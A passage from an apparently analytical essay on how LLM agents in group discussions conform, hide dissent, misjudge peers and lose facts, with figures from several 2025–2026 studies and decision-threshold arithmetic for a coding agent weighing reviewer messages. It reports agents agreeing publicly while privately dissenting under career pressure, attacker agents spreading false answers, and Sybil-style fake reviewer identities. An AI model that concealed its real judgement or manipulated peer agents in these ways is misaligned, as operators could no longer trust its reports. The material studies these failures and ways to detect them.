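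How much a model knew did not reliably predict how well it resisted attackers. On one dataset, Tencent's HY3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B each knew 85% of the answers before any discussion. With three attackers present, HY3 agents ended with the false answer on 25% of the questions whose answers they had known, and GPT-OSS-120B agents did so on 80%. An operator who picks a reviewing model for its accuracy may therefore get one that gives up correct answers easily.

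### Agents that agreed aloud and dissented off the record

Ghaffarizadeh, Mohaddes and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, found mismatches mostly in the opposite direction. Two agents on the same model spent five rounds discussing whether to submit a scientific manuscript, promote a colleague or endorse a climate bill. In the promotion case, one agent played a manager who doubted that the candidate was ready, and the other played a senior leader sponsoring the candidate.

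Before each public message, the researchers asked the agent for an "off-the-record" response that the other agent would never see. The private response and the public message each began with one of two decision labels, such as "promote" or "do not promote", so the researchers could compare them directly. Only the public messages entered the conversation history.

The researchers then added facts that made it harder for the manager to disagree. In one version, the senior leader had secured the manager's last promotion. In another, the leader would soon help decide the manager's next one. Two other versions added facts that supported the manager's doubts. No version told the agents to agree. The researchers ran each of the ten models five times on every combination of three decisions and five versions, for a total of 750 runs.

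The less powerful agent's public and private labels differed in 2.8% of turns without added facts, 0.5% with facts that supported its own position, and 39.9% when disagreement had bad consequences. The more powerful agent's labels differed in less than 3% of turns on average, whatever the researchers added. Longer prompts alone therefore can't explain the gap. The table shows the results for the less powerful agent.

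| Model | No added facts | Past favour from the other agent | Other agent's future power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 92.0% | 90.7% |
| Grok 4 | 0.0% | 85.3% | 70.7% |
| GLM-5 | 5.4% | 82.7% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 0.0% | 37.3% | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 20.0% | 21.3% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 5.3% | 25.3% | 9.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 12.0% | 30.7% | 0.0% |
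| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.4% | 13.3% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 9.3% | 9.3% |

Each percentage comes from 75 turns in 15 conversations, so small differences between models mean little. The gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 is far too large to dismiss for that reason, so a coding agent that doesn't know which model a reviewer runs on can't tell how reliably the reviewer's public agreement reflects its private answer.

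A model whose public and private labels rarely differ hasn't always resisted the pressure, because both can shift together. When the other agent had future power, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's public and private labels never differed, but both agreed with that agent in a third of turns, up from about one in ten without added facts.

DeepSeek V3.2 agreed with the more powerful agent in 10.7% of public messages and 26.7% of off-the-record ones. These figures imply that in 14 of its 16 mismatches, it opposed the other agent publicly and agreed privately. In one off-the-record response to the manuscript case, it cited the senior colleague's influence over tenure as part of its reason for delaying submission. The off-the-record responses had no audience, but the prompt still included the career risk, so pressure could affect the private answer as well.

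In other private responses, agents gave the same pressure as their reason for conceding publicly. One agent wrote that it had sided with the committee to honour its sponsor's influence, although the evidence for promotion was still insufficient.

The prompts may have encouraged this behaviour. In one version of the climate case, the agent learns that its organisation once hid its reservations, supported the coalition's chair in public and later received a large grant. A model that does the same is following an example in its prompt. The manager's role description also includes what the manager would prefer if the decision rested only on documented evidence, which suggests that it may rest on something else. The 39.9% therefore measures what models write in roles with divided loyalties. A reviewer could have such a role if its instructions mention that the client will soon decide whether to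 renew its contract with the reviewer's operator.

### Sixteen dissenters in a group of twenty

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) studied pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately reject a norm but support it publicly because each thinks few others object. The experiment used eight models and 100 scenarios, including one in which a neighbourhood association considers phasing out petrol leaf blowers. Of the 20 agents in each group, 16 were prompted to oppose the policy privately and four to support it.

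The dissenters' prompts also described signs that other people supported the policy, and told the agents to share their thoughts while fitting in. YS first asked each agent privately what it truly thought. The group then held two rounds of discussion, with eight randomly chosen speakers in each. The average share of dissenters who did not voice opposition ranged from 64% for GPT-4o-mini to 94% for Kimi-K2.7.

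The dissenters may simply have been following instructions, since the prompts told them to fit in. To test this, YS removed both that instruction and the description of other people's support. Llama 3.3 70B's conformity rate fell from 92% to 52%, so the removed text explained much of its conformity. Kimi-K2.7's rate fell only from 94% to 92%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 79% to 89%.

In a further stage, a participant openly voiced serious concerns and asked whether anyone shared them. YS counted a scenario as a cascade if opposition then rose by more than 30 percentage points. Cascades occurred in 48% of scenarios with GPT-4o, in at most 26% with any other model, and in none with Kimi-K2.7. One candid reviewer may therefore do little to draw out others' doubts.

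A program measured public opposition crudely, by searching each statement for words such as "concerns" or "reasonable", and it counted neutral statements as conforming. The assigned objections were often moderate. Opponents of the leaf-blower rule, for example, accepted its aim but worried about its cost and timetable, so an agent could sincerely say something that sounded neutral. Human readers agreed with the program on 82 of 100 sampled scenarios. They found more conformity than it did (70% against 58%), so the keywords probably didn't inflate the result, at least for GPT-4o-mini, the only model in this check.

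A more serious gap is that YS asked agents for their own views only before the discussion, when the prompt had just given them those views. The results therefore don't show whether agents kept their objections or were persuaded by the discussion. Some agents later answered a question about how many of their peers were opposed, and they underestimated the number.

### Why the mismatches run in opposite directions

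The three experiments differed in more than the direction of their results.

| | Huang and colleagues | Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues | YS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of pressure | One or three agents in ten repeat a false claim | One agent has done the other a favour or will have power over it | Most people seem to support a norm |
| Source of the agent's first view | What the model knows about a fact | A leaning in the agent's role | An objection in the prompt |
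| Private question | Before the discussion and after every round | Before every public message | Once, before the discussion |
| Public measure | Free conversation, labelled by a model | A choice between two labels | Keywords |
| Usual mismatch | Accepts the claim privately, seldom endorses it | Agrees publicly, dissents privately | Agrees publicly, with an assigned private objection |

Moscovici's theory offers one explanation, since the attackers were a minority and the supporters of the norm appeared to be a majority. But majority or minority status alone can't explain the results. The manager who gave in to a senior leader faced only one other agent. When one attacker was paired with one ordinary agent, the ordinary agent accepted the false answer about as often as agents in groups of ten did, even though the attacker was no longer in a minority.

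The risk of disagreeing fits the evidence better as an explanation. The manager risked a promotion by dissenting in public, and asking the question off the record removed much of that risk. An agent that thought Wyndham wrote *The Kraken Wakes* risked nothing by saying so. The attackers could influence it only by convincing it that their answer was true, and once convinced, it had no reason to return to its old answer in private.

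The type of belief also matters. A model that only half remembers where a painter was born can reasonably treat three confident statements as evidence. The manager's doubts, by contrast, came from a role description that the researchers included in every call, public or private. The model was therefore given those doubts again with the next private question, however persuasive the discussion had been.

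An assigned belief may also be shallow. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that bakers typically bake cakes at 450°F (instead of 350°F). When a fact came from a system prompt, the model used it in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, but often abandoned it when challenged. Some of the dissenters in YS's experiment may have held their objections just as weakly and dropped them at the first sign of disagreement.

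The wording of the private question could make private answers more or less like the public messages. Huang and colleagues told agents to answer from their knowledge and from what the group had discussed, which encourages them to repeat the group's answer. YS asked what agents "TRULY" thought and promised that nobody else would see the response, which may suggest that an honest answer should differ from a public one.

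Both kinds of mismatch can occur in the same group. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, gave teams of agents problems whose clues were split among the members. In every round, each agent produced a public answer and a private one from the same input. The researchers looked at cases where an agent's previous private answer differed from the visible majority's, and estimated two rates:

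- c, the share of these cases in which the agent publicly stated the majority's answer;
- a, the share of those public concessions in which its private answer moved to the majority's as well.

Let c be the share of cases in which agents publicly conform, and a the share of those in which their private answers also change. The rate of compliance without acceptance is then c(1 − a), and the rate of acceptance is ca. If c is 0.6 and a is 0.5, agents hide their dissent in 30% of cases and no longer dissent in another 30%. Mansuri and colleagues call c the "withholding rate", although it includes agents whose private answers had changed.

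Their model also predicts when a few agents with the right answer can win over a mistaken group. Let γ be the net rate at which agents that face open dissent move towards the right answer. The correct minority grows if open dissent corrects agents faster than the majority converts them:

(1 − c)γ > ca, or c < γ / (γ + a)

With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the group can recover as long as c is below 0.55. If a is only 0.2, that limit rises to 0.75. A group can therefore recover even when many agents stay silent, provided they keep their own answers, because they may still speak up in a later round. Recovery is less likely if agents that go along with the majority also come to accept its answer.

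The experiments covered nine language models and broadly supported the theoretical model. Groups gained less from discussion the further c rose above its critical value, both on the researchers' own task and on two of three other benchmarks. Telling agents to answer honestly lowered c, and telling them to value cohesion raised it. Switching reasoning off in the same language model had no consistent effect on c, but it lowered a, and groups then gained more from discussion. When the researchers forced agents to state their private answers, only one of four language models, GPT-4o-mini, benefited. The other three models' public answers already matched their private ones.

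### What a private answer measures

A private answer is still an output, and Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues explicitly reject the idea that off-the-record responses are the model's true beliefs. Mansuri and colleagues also treat private answers as operational measurements. Huang and colleagues say the private answer is meant to reflect the agent's "belief", but they define belief as the answer an agent gives from its current context. They also carried out the most thorough checks of the method.

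The private question came at the end of a round, so an agent that changed its mind after speaking would wrongly appear to have hidden its view. This rarely explained a mismatch, because 87.7% of the false private answers predated the round. The researchers also compared the first speaker's message in each round with its private answer from just before the round, since no other message could come between the two. The private answer was false in 50.7% of these turns and the message endorsed the claim in 19.8%, almost the same as in the full results.

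The agents might instead have been summarising the discussion or trying to be consistent with their earlier messages. To test this, the researchers rebuilt the final private question for a sample of conversations and asked it again in different ways.

| Question | Agents giving the false answer |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 58.8% |
| What do you yourself believe? | 53.1% |
| The same, with the agent's own messages anonymised | 53.9% |
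| What did the group conclude? | 61.5% |

When the question asked for their own view, agents kept 86.4% of their false answers and returned to the true answer in 9.1% of cases. Some gave the true answer as their own while reporting that the group had settled on the false one, so they could tell the two questions apart. The original wording therefore slightly exaggerated private acceptance but didn't create it. The drop in private acceptance ranged from 15 points for Gemma 4 to none for Mistral Small 3.2.

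The labels were another source of error. A judge from a different model family relabelled 200 private answers and, after weighting, agreed with the original judge on 87.5% of them. Cohen's kappa was 0.82, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Correcting for the disagreements would lower the final rate with three attackers from 60.5% to 57.8%. Huang and colleagues warn that public stance is harder to label and that a judge can easily miss an implicit endorsement, so the true rate of public endorsement may be above 19.7%, which would make the mismatch smaller.

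These checks show that the private answers were stable. Researchers would need other evidence to show that those answers are closer to what the agent believes than its public messages are. Slocum and colleagues propose three tests of how deeply a model believes a claim: whether it uses the claim in related tasks, whether it keeps the claim when challenged, and whether it represents the claim internally as it does known facts. For example, researchers could ask an agent that privately names Muriel Spark as the author of *The Kraken Wakes* to list Spark's novels, and see whether it includes the book. They could then point out the error and see whether the agent defends its answer.

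The tests can give different results. Facts Slocum and colleagues supplied in a prompt usually passed the test of related tasks but failed the other two. Facts they taught through further training on invented documents often passed all three, unless the facts contradicted basic knowledge. Like a fact supplied in a prompt, a false answer an agent picks up in a discussion exists only in its context. It may guide the agent's next action but disappear when someone challenges it or clears the agent's memory. Internal readouts could add evidence, since Ni and Zou found traces of the original premise in agents that had given in to a unanimous majority.

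An interpretationist would take the better proxy for an agent's belief to be whichever answer predicts more of its later behavior. The three experiments recorded what agents said but gave them no later decisions that depended on it. A direct test would let an agent discuss a module, record its public and private verdicts, and then have it choose whether to send its operator's payments through the module. If the choice usually matched the private verdict, an operator would have good reason to prefer that verdict to the public one.

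Until someone runs such a test, an operator can at least ask the private question both before and after the discussion, and in more than one wording. If the reviewer's verdict changes, the operator can ask which new evidence changed it. The coding agent has no private channel to the reviewers, but it can ask for each reviewer's verdict before they see one another's. It can also ask each of them specific yes-or-no questions, such as whether the module handles payments that cross midnight at the end of a month, so that a reviewer can't leave its view unclear by changing the subject.

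## Whether agents read one another correctly

The coding agent has to guess what each reviewer thinks from what they say in front of the others. This guess is a second-order belief, a belief about what another agent believes. A wrong guess can do harm even if the coding agent judges the module well on its own. Suppose it doubts that the module handles month ends, and then reads vague, mildly favourable comments from three reviewers. If it concludes that they all privately think the module is safe, it may drop a doubt that all three share.

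### Guessing from ambiguous comments

In *Phantom Consensus*, Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) put nine models in this position. Phantom consensus is their term for public agreement on a decision that the agents' private judgements don't support. Their test has 480 cases from finance, content moderation, hiring, health privacy and workplace safety. In each case, an agent must let something proceed, block it or defer it for review, and the facts support one of these answers. In one case, a bank's client wants to move $5 million through several new anonymous digital wallets. The client's paperwork is complete but its explanation is vague, so the bank should defer.

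Four agents running on the same model judged every case under five conditions:

- Alone: the agent saw only the case.
- Ambiguous comments: the agent also read comments, attributed to the other agents, that hinted at a particular wrong answer without stating a vote. In the bank case, one comment noted that the client had supplied all the required documents. The agent gave its own decision and its estimate of what the others privately believed.
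- Neutral comments: the comments favoured no answer, for example by saying that the decision should depend on the evidence.
- Explicit vote: the prompt stated that a majority of the other agents supported the wrong answer.
- Disclosure: the agent saw the ambiguous comments together with the decisions that the other three had made alone.

The table shows the percentage of correct decisions in each condition. The last column shows how often an agent's estimate of its peers' views differed from the majority of their private decisions.

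| Model | Alone | Ambiguous comments | Neutral comments | Explicit vote | Disclosure | Wrong about peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6 | 61.2 | 75.2 | 65.5 | 78.2 | 77.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.3 | 62.2 | 79.8 | 70.0 | 78.1 | 74.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.7 | 66.0 | 74.9 | 66.3 | 78.7 | 66.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 73.1 | 42.1 | 77.1 | 49.0 | 72.5 | 67.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80.1 | 57.9 | 81.1 | 63.4 | 80.4 | 64.9 |
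| Phi-4 | 76.0 | 59.3 | 79.2 | 62.1 | 75.3 | 70.5 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 63.7 | 47.0 | 68.0 | 33.1 | 62.0 | 60.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8 | 59.8 | 57.2 | 34.6 | 56.1 | 73.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.0 | 29.2 | 72.8 | 26.1 | 77.1 | 55.6 |

Every model did worse after reading the ambiguous comments. In 47.3% of cases, at least three of the four Qwen 2.5 7B agents answered correctly on their own, but at most one did afterwards. This kind of group failure was least common with Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 9.8%.

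Most models did about as well with neutral comments as they did alone, so extra text doesn't explain the drop in accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B is an exception, since neutral comments hurt it slightly more than ambiguous ones. Openly reporting a majority vote for the wrong answer also lowered accuracy, but six of the nine models did better with that report than with comments that only hinted at it.

The agents were poor judges of what their peers believed. Several models did worse than picking one of the three answers at random, which would be wrong about 67% of the time.

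### Whether wrong guesses about peers caused the errors

The comments were scripted, and the agents whose private decisions served as the correct answers had not written them. The prompt told each agent to estimate its peers' beliefs from the comments alone, so an agent that read the comments perfectly would have given the wrong estimate. The error rates therefore reflect both how misleading the comments were and how badly the agents read them. Comments that real peers write could be better or worse evidence of what those peers think.

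The comments also contained reasons, so an agent that read about the client's complete paperwork may have changed its mind about the client without considering what its peers believed. This could explain why, in six models, hints did more damage than an explicit vote, which came without reasons.

Each agent may also have fitted its estimate of its peers' views to its own decision, because it wrote the decision first. The models that misjudged their peers most often did not lose the most accuracy. Gemini 3.5 Flash misjudged its peers most often and lost 16 percentage points, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so least often and lost 48.

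Sheshanarayana and colleagues acknowledge that their overall figures can't show whether the two kinds of error occurred in the same decisions, or whether one caused the other, but they describe one case in which both occurred. Four Qwen 2.5 32B agents each chose to defer when alone, switched to "proceed" after the comments, and reported that the group privately favoured proceeding.

Disclosure corrected many of the errors. Among agents that were right alone but wrong after seeing the comments, the share that returned to the right answer ranged from 62% for Llama 3.1 8B to 100% for Mistral Small 24B. This would be expected if false beliefs about peers had caused the errors, but disclosure also gave each agent three answers, most of them correct, that it could copy.

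Researchers could separate these explanations by presenting the same comments as notes in the case file instead of as messages from peers. If accuracy fell just as far, beliefs about peers would not be needed to explain the drop. In the meantime, an operator can use the result by recording each agent's verdict before the discussion and showing the verdicts to the whole group.

### What agreement proves

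A coding agent that knows what its reviewers think still has to decide how strongly their agreement supports their conclusion. Suppose it starts at even odds that a module is sound, and each of three reviewers is right 80% of the time. A reviewer is four times as likely to write "safe" about a sound module (0.8) as about a faulty one (0.2), so each independent "safe" multiplies the odds by 4. Three of them raise the odds to 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. If the second and third reviewers just repeat the first, the odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80%.

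Partial copying gives a figure in between. Suppose the second and third reviewers each copy the first half of the time and otherwise judge for themselves. If the module is sound and the first reviewer has written "safe", each of them writes "safe" with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If it is faulty, the figure is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The odds after three "safe" messages are then:

(0.8 × 0.9²) / (0.2 × 0.6²) = 9 to 1

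In all three cases, the coding agent sees the same thing, three messages that say "safe".

A dishonest operator can exploit this by posting under several identities, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. If it approves the module under ten names, a coding agent that counts them as ten independent reviewers will calculate odds of more than a million to one. The correct odds are at most 4 to 1, and they remain 1 to 1 if the operator would have approved the module regardless of its condition. Signed messages don't solve the problem, because one operator can produce a valid signature for every name.

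Honest reviewers can mislead the coding agent in the same way if they all run on the same model. Suppose one faulty module in ten has a fault that this model never notices. All copies of the model will then approve at least 10% of faulty modules, so their unanimous approval can multiply the odds that a module is sound by at most 10, however many copies agree.

Copies of a model can share nearly all of their errors. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five GPT-4o agents answer 4,900 multiple-choice questions without communicating. The paper calls the answers independent only in that sense. A single agent was right 75.1% of the time and the majority vote 76.2%. If the agents' errors had been statistically independent, the majority would have been right about 90% of the time. The researchers had set the model to its least random mode, which makes copies more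 alike. In the phantom-consensus experiment, too, agents were hardly more accurate when they saw their peers' private decisions than when they worked alone.

The coding agent can estimate how strongly two reviewers' errors are correlated if it has a record of their past claims and whether each was correct. If each reviewer is wrong about 20% of modules and their errors are independent, both should be wrong about only 4%. If both are wrong about 18%, the second reviewer adds almost no information to the first. The coding agent needs many checked claims to tell these cases apart, and it has none for reviewers with new names.

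### Why agents in a debate converge

Agents that discuss a question usually end up closer to agreement, but not always because they influenced one another. Hao and colleagues took the 1,040 questions on which their five agents had disagreed and had each agent answer again in three separate calls. In one call the agent only reconsidered its own answer, in another it saw its peers' answers, and in the third it saw their answers and reasoning. This gave 5,200 cases, one for each agent and question. The table shows three groups of cases in which an agent changed its answer, and how the answer changed.

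| Pattern | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed without seeing peers | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Held firm alone, but adopted a peer's answer on seeing peers' answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Adopted a peer's answer only on seeing the reasoning | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

The agents changed 37% of their answers without seeing a peer's answer. In the cases where they kept their answer when alone, they adopted a peer's answer 29.3% of the time. A researcher who only compared answers from before and after agents saw their peers' answers would have counted changes in 46.9% of cases, and might have attributed all of them to conformity.

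The 37% partly reflects the wording of the prompt. On a different set of questions, GPT-4o changed 16.7% of its answers when told to reconsider and 8.8% when told only to answer again. Models also differ greatly in stability. On the main question set, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers without seeing peers, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. If a reviewer running on an unstable model switches to the majority's verdict, the coding agent learns little about whether the majority persuaded the reviewer.

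Adopting a peer's answer corrected an agent slightly more often than it misled one. In a further test, Hao and colleagues controlled how many of an agent's four peers gave the right answer. The agent was right 5.6% of the time with no correct peers, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. So a lone correct peer seldom persuaded the agent, and the agent did well mainly when most of its peers were right.

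The discussion also did not make the group's majority vote more accurate. The vote was right on 77.35% of all 4,900 questions, whether the agents had read one another's reasoning or each had reconsidered alone, and the discussion used 57% more tokens. When the agents most likely to adopt a peer's answer were told to think independently, they adopted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, and accuracy did not detectably improve.

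Oh, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents*, propose a formula for how debate between copies of a model strengthens whatever view was most common at the start. They used Fibonacci Nim, a game of removing objects from a pile, because they could calculate the best move in each position. Let p₀ be the probability that the model chooses a given move before the debate, and pₜ the probability after t rounds. When two agents meet, either both favour the move or only one does, and in the second case it wins with probability p₀:

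pₜ₊₁ = pₜ² + 2pₜ(1 − pₜ)p₀

Under the formula, a move that starts with 60% support reaches 74% after three rounds, and one that starts with 40% falls to 26%, regardless of whether the move is good. The formula fitted the results closely, with an average error of −2.5%, and moves that started above 50% gained support whether they were right or wrong. The evidence comes from one game and mostly older models. Where the formula holds, a coding agent learns no more from seeing 74% support after a debate than from seeing the 60% before it.

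Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, suggest another cause. Three agents diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms over five further rounds, and each saw one neighbour's previous answer. Sometimes an agent's probability for the correct disease rose above the highest probability that any of them had started with. Agents that only averaged their opinions could never do this. Pokharel and Dantu therefore give each agent a hidden anchor, a fixed opinion that keeps pulling it regardless of its neighbour:

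new x = x + α(n − x) + β(b − x)

Here x is the agent's current probability, n is its neighbour's and b is the anchor, while α and β set the strength of each pull. With x = 0.60, n = 0.70, b = 0.95 and both strengths at 0.3, the agent moves to 0.735, which is higher than both its own earlier probability and its neighbour's.

The anchor gave clearly better predictions than averaging for only one of three models. On runs not used for fitting, it explained 44% of the variation in Llama 3.1 70B's changes, compared with about 5% for averaging. It did no better than averaging for Qwen3-32B and much worse for gpt-oss-20b. Pokharel and Dantu note that they inferred the anchor from stated probabilities and did not find it inside the model.

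Confidence may also rise because agents treat each other's opinions as independent evidence. Two agents that do this and each start at 80% should both move to odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, even without an anchor. In this experiment that would have been a mistake, because the agents had all read the same symptoms. Pokharel and Dantu compared their formula only with averaging, so their results can't rule out this explanation.

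### Facts that disappear during discussion

Agents can also agree because they have stopped mentioning the facts that divided them. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) broke 710 moral dilemmas and 1,044 news issues into short factual statements, and marked as critical those that could change someone's judgement. They gave each agent some of the facts and an initial stance of yes or no, then ran three rounds of discussion. After each round, another model checked which facts still appeared in the agents' messages.

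By the end, between 22% and 73% of the critical facts no longer appeared in any agent's message, depending on the model, the type of issue and who could read whom. Agents normally lose some facts when they summarise, but interaction made the loss much worse. GPT-4.1 agents dropped 19.2% of the critical facts about news issues when they wrote three rounds without reading one another, and 67.8% when they could all read one another. The surviving facts were also more general than the lost ones, so a group of reviewers might keep "the tests pass" and drop "no test covers the end of the month".

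The agents' stances converged as the facts disappeared. In 59% to 76% of cases, the final majority matched the answer the same model gave when asked directly. For yes-or-no questions, about half would match by chance, so the model's own leaning explains only part of the convergence.

Agents that Wan and colleagues prompted to be stubborn kept more varied stances but lost about as many facts as the others. A group that mixed GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 60% of the critical facts, compared with 36% for a group of three GPT versions. Mixing the models may have helped little, because groups that used only one of the three kept 32%, 65% and 72%, an average of 56%.

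False information could spread while true facts disappeared. When one agent received an invented story as its evidence, 37.4% of the other agents repeated it in their conclusions. A coding agent that read only those conclusions would see several agents making a claim that came from a single source. It can reduce both problems by asking each reviewer for its evidence before the discussion and comparing that evidence with the group's final report.

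### Prompting agents to think about their peers

Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others believe and intend. Builders can prompt an agent to do this by having it write what it expects its peers to think or do before it acts. Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this in a simulated city where three agents delivered food, medicine and security to districts whose health declined when supplies ran short. In some runs, each agent first wrote private predictions about the other two. In some, it also wrote its own beliefs about the city, and a logic program checked them for contradictions.

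The results varied by model. GPT-4o did well with or without the predictions. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved when it had both the predictions and the belief check, while Llama 3.1 8B did best with predictions alone and got worse when the belief check was added. Weaker models often predicted their peers' actions wrongly and coordinated badly because they relied on those predictions. Kostka and Chudziak did not test for statistical significance, and all five of their models are now old, so the experiment is better evidence that such prompts can hurt performance than of how often they help.

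Accurate reasoning about a peer can fail too if the peer reasons in the same way. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, give the example of two drivers who meet on a narrow road. Each predicts that the other will keep going, so both swerve to the same side and crash. The researchers distinguish three depths of reasoning:

- Depth 0: the agent doesn't model its partner's reasoning.
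- Depth 1: it assumes that its partner is at depth 0.
- Depth 2: it assumes that its partner is at depth 1.

Two agents repeatedly chose between options A and B without communicating, and scored only when their choices differed. Pairs whose reasoning depths differed by one earned the maximum of 75 points. All other pairs averaged between 0 and 22 points, including pairs in which both agents reasoned at depth 2. More reasoning about a partner therefore helped only when it suited how that partner reasoned. Mu and colleagues designed an agent that estimates its partner's depth by checking which depth best predicted the partner's past moves, and report that it coordinated well with different kinds of partner. This method needs repeated interaction, which a coding agent doesn't have with a new reviewer.

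*Agents That Model Agents* (Chergui, Fernández-Martínez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more specific use of second-order beliefs, for agents that manage mobile networks. A peer may disagree with the receiver because it has seen something the receiver hasn't, or because it has misread evidence that both have. To distinguish these cases, the receiver works out what an agent with the peer's data should have reported. It then divides the peer's stated confidence by the distance between the peer's actual report and the expected one, and gives the peer more weight when the result is higher.

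The idea was tested in a simulation with five agents running on a 1-billion-parameter model. In the simulated scenario, so many phones tried to reconnect after an outage that they blocked ordinary data traffic. Four agents, including the receiver, had no training on such events and took the drop in traffic to mean that the network was idle. Only the fifth, the Mobility Manager, recognised the overload. The table shows how the receiver weighted its four peers.

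| Peer | Report | Stated confidence | Distance from expected report | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility Manager | Overload (right) | 40.0 | 6.7 | 0.45 |
| Energy Saver | Idle (wrong) | 3.2 | 2.6 | 0.17 |
| Slice Guardian | Idle (wrong) | 3.4 | 2.7 | 0.16 |
| Anomaly Detector | Idle (wrong) | 2.9 | 12.0 | 0.04 |

With these weights, the receiver chose the right action in every trial. When it considered its peers' reports without working out what those peers should have concluded, it chose correctly in 5% of trials. When it added a third level of reasoning, about what its peers believed about its own beliefs, it chose correctly in 8%.

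The right peer won because it stated far more confidence than the others. Its report was further from what the receiver expected than two of the three wrong reports were. If the Slice Guardian had been wrong with a stated confidence of 40, its ratio would have been about 15, more than twice the Mobility Manager's 6. Chergui and colleagues would discourage overconfidence with a proper scoring rule that sets each agent's long-term reputation. They list getting reliable confidence figures from language models as an open problem. The receiver also has to know which data each peer reads, and in their network this information is public.

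The coding agent would have to ask its reviewers for this information, but it could then make the same comparison without the formula. If a reviewer ran only the unit tests, the coding agent should expect it to report that the tests passed, and should discount its claim that the module is safe to deploy. If one reviewer disagrees with the rest and cites a log they never opened, the others' agreement is no reason to dismiss the warning, and the coding agent should read the log.

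## When a message is enough to act on

Reading a reviewer's log and asking for a second opinion both take time, during which the module earns nothing. At some point, the coding agent should stop checking and act on the message it has. That point depends on how likely the claim is to be true and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### The threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that the module is safe, G the gain from releasing a safe module, and L the loss from releasing a faulty one. If the coding agent holds the module back, it gains and loses nothing. If it releases the module, it gains pG − (1 − p)L on average. It should therefore release the module when:

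p > L / (G + L)

To estimate p, the coding agent has to allow for honest mistakes as well as dishonesty. Take the reviewer with a 30% chance of being strategic, whose message left a probability of 0.83 that it believes the module is safe. If modules are safe 95% of the time when the reviewer believes so and 30% of the time otherwise, then:

P(safe) = 0.83 × 0.95 + 0.17 × 0.30 ≈ 0.84

The table applies the rule to two modules with this probability. Releasing either one gains 1 if it is safe.

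| | A failure costs 9 | A failure costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Average result of releasing | −0.60 | +0.68 |
| Best choice without a check | Hold back | Release |
| Value of a perfect check | 0.84 | 0.16 |

With a perfect check, the coding agent would release the module only if it was safe, and would earn 0.84 on average. Without the check, it would earn 0 in the first case and 0.68 in the second, so the check is worth 0.84 in the first case and 0.16 in the second.

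In both cases, the coding agent's opinion of the reviewer doesn't affect the decision. If it were sure that the reviewer was honest, the probability that the module is safe would be 0.89, still below 0.90. If it were sure that the reviewer writes "safe" about everything, the probability would be about 0.76, still above 0.50. Its opinion matters only if a failure would be roughly three to eight times as bad as a success would be good.

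The coding agent may also be able to do the work itself. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) derives the threshold for this case. If a finished task is worth r, and the receiver can do it at a cost of e or delegate it for a fee c, the receiver should delegate when the probability of success exceeds 1 − (e − c)/r. This is the same rule, with G = e − c and L = r − (e − c). For a task worth 10 that costs 4 to do and 1 to delegate, the threshold is 0.7. The threshold rises as e falls.

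### Checks worth paying for

Real checks are imperfect. Suppose the coding agent has a set of tests that the reviewer didn't use, which safe modules pass 95% of the time and faulty ones 30% of the time. A pass raises the probability that the module is safe from 0.84 to 0.94. If the loss from releasing a faulty module is 9, this is enough to justify a release, and the tests are worth about 0.37. If the loss is 1, the coding agent would release the module anyway, so the tests help only when the module fails them, and they are worth 0.07. If the loss is 49, the threshold is 0.98 and even a pass leaves the coding agent below it, so the tests are worth nothing.

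Language models often pay for useless checks like these. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, wrote 324 scenarios in which a model could rely on a partner, check it, help it or take over, and calculated the best choice at each of three steps. In 74 scenarios, the model could begin by paying to test one of two partners. The test cost more than it was worth in 32 of these, but Claude Sonnet 5 still bought one in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Together, the seven models bought 108 needless tests, 61 of which would have had no value even if free. Some models also skipped tests that were worth buying, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in 8 of 42 cases. GPT-5.6 Sol did far better than the others, making the best choice at all three steps in 96.9% of the scenarios.

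When Chu and Huang gave GPT-6 Luna the exact probabilities in 24 scenarios, it corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones. An operator can avoid such errors by having a separate program compare the probability with the threshold.

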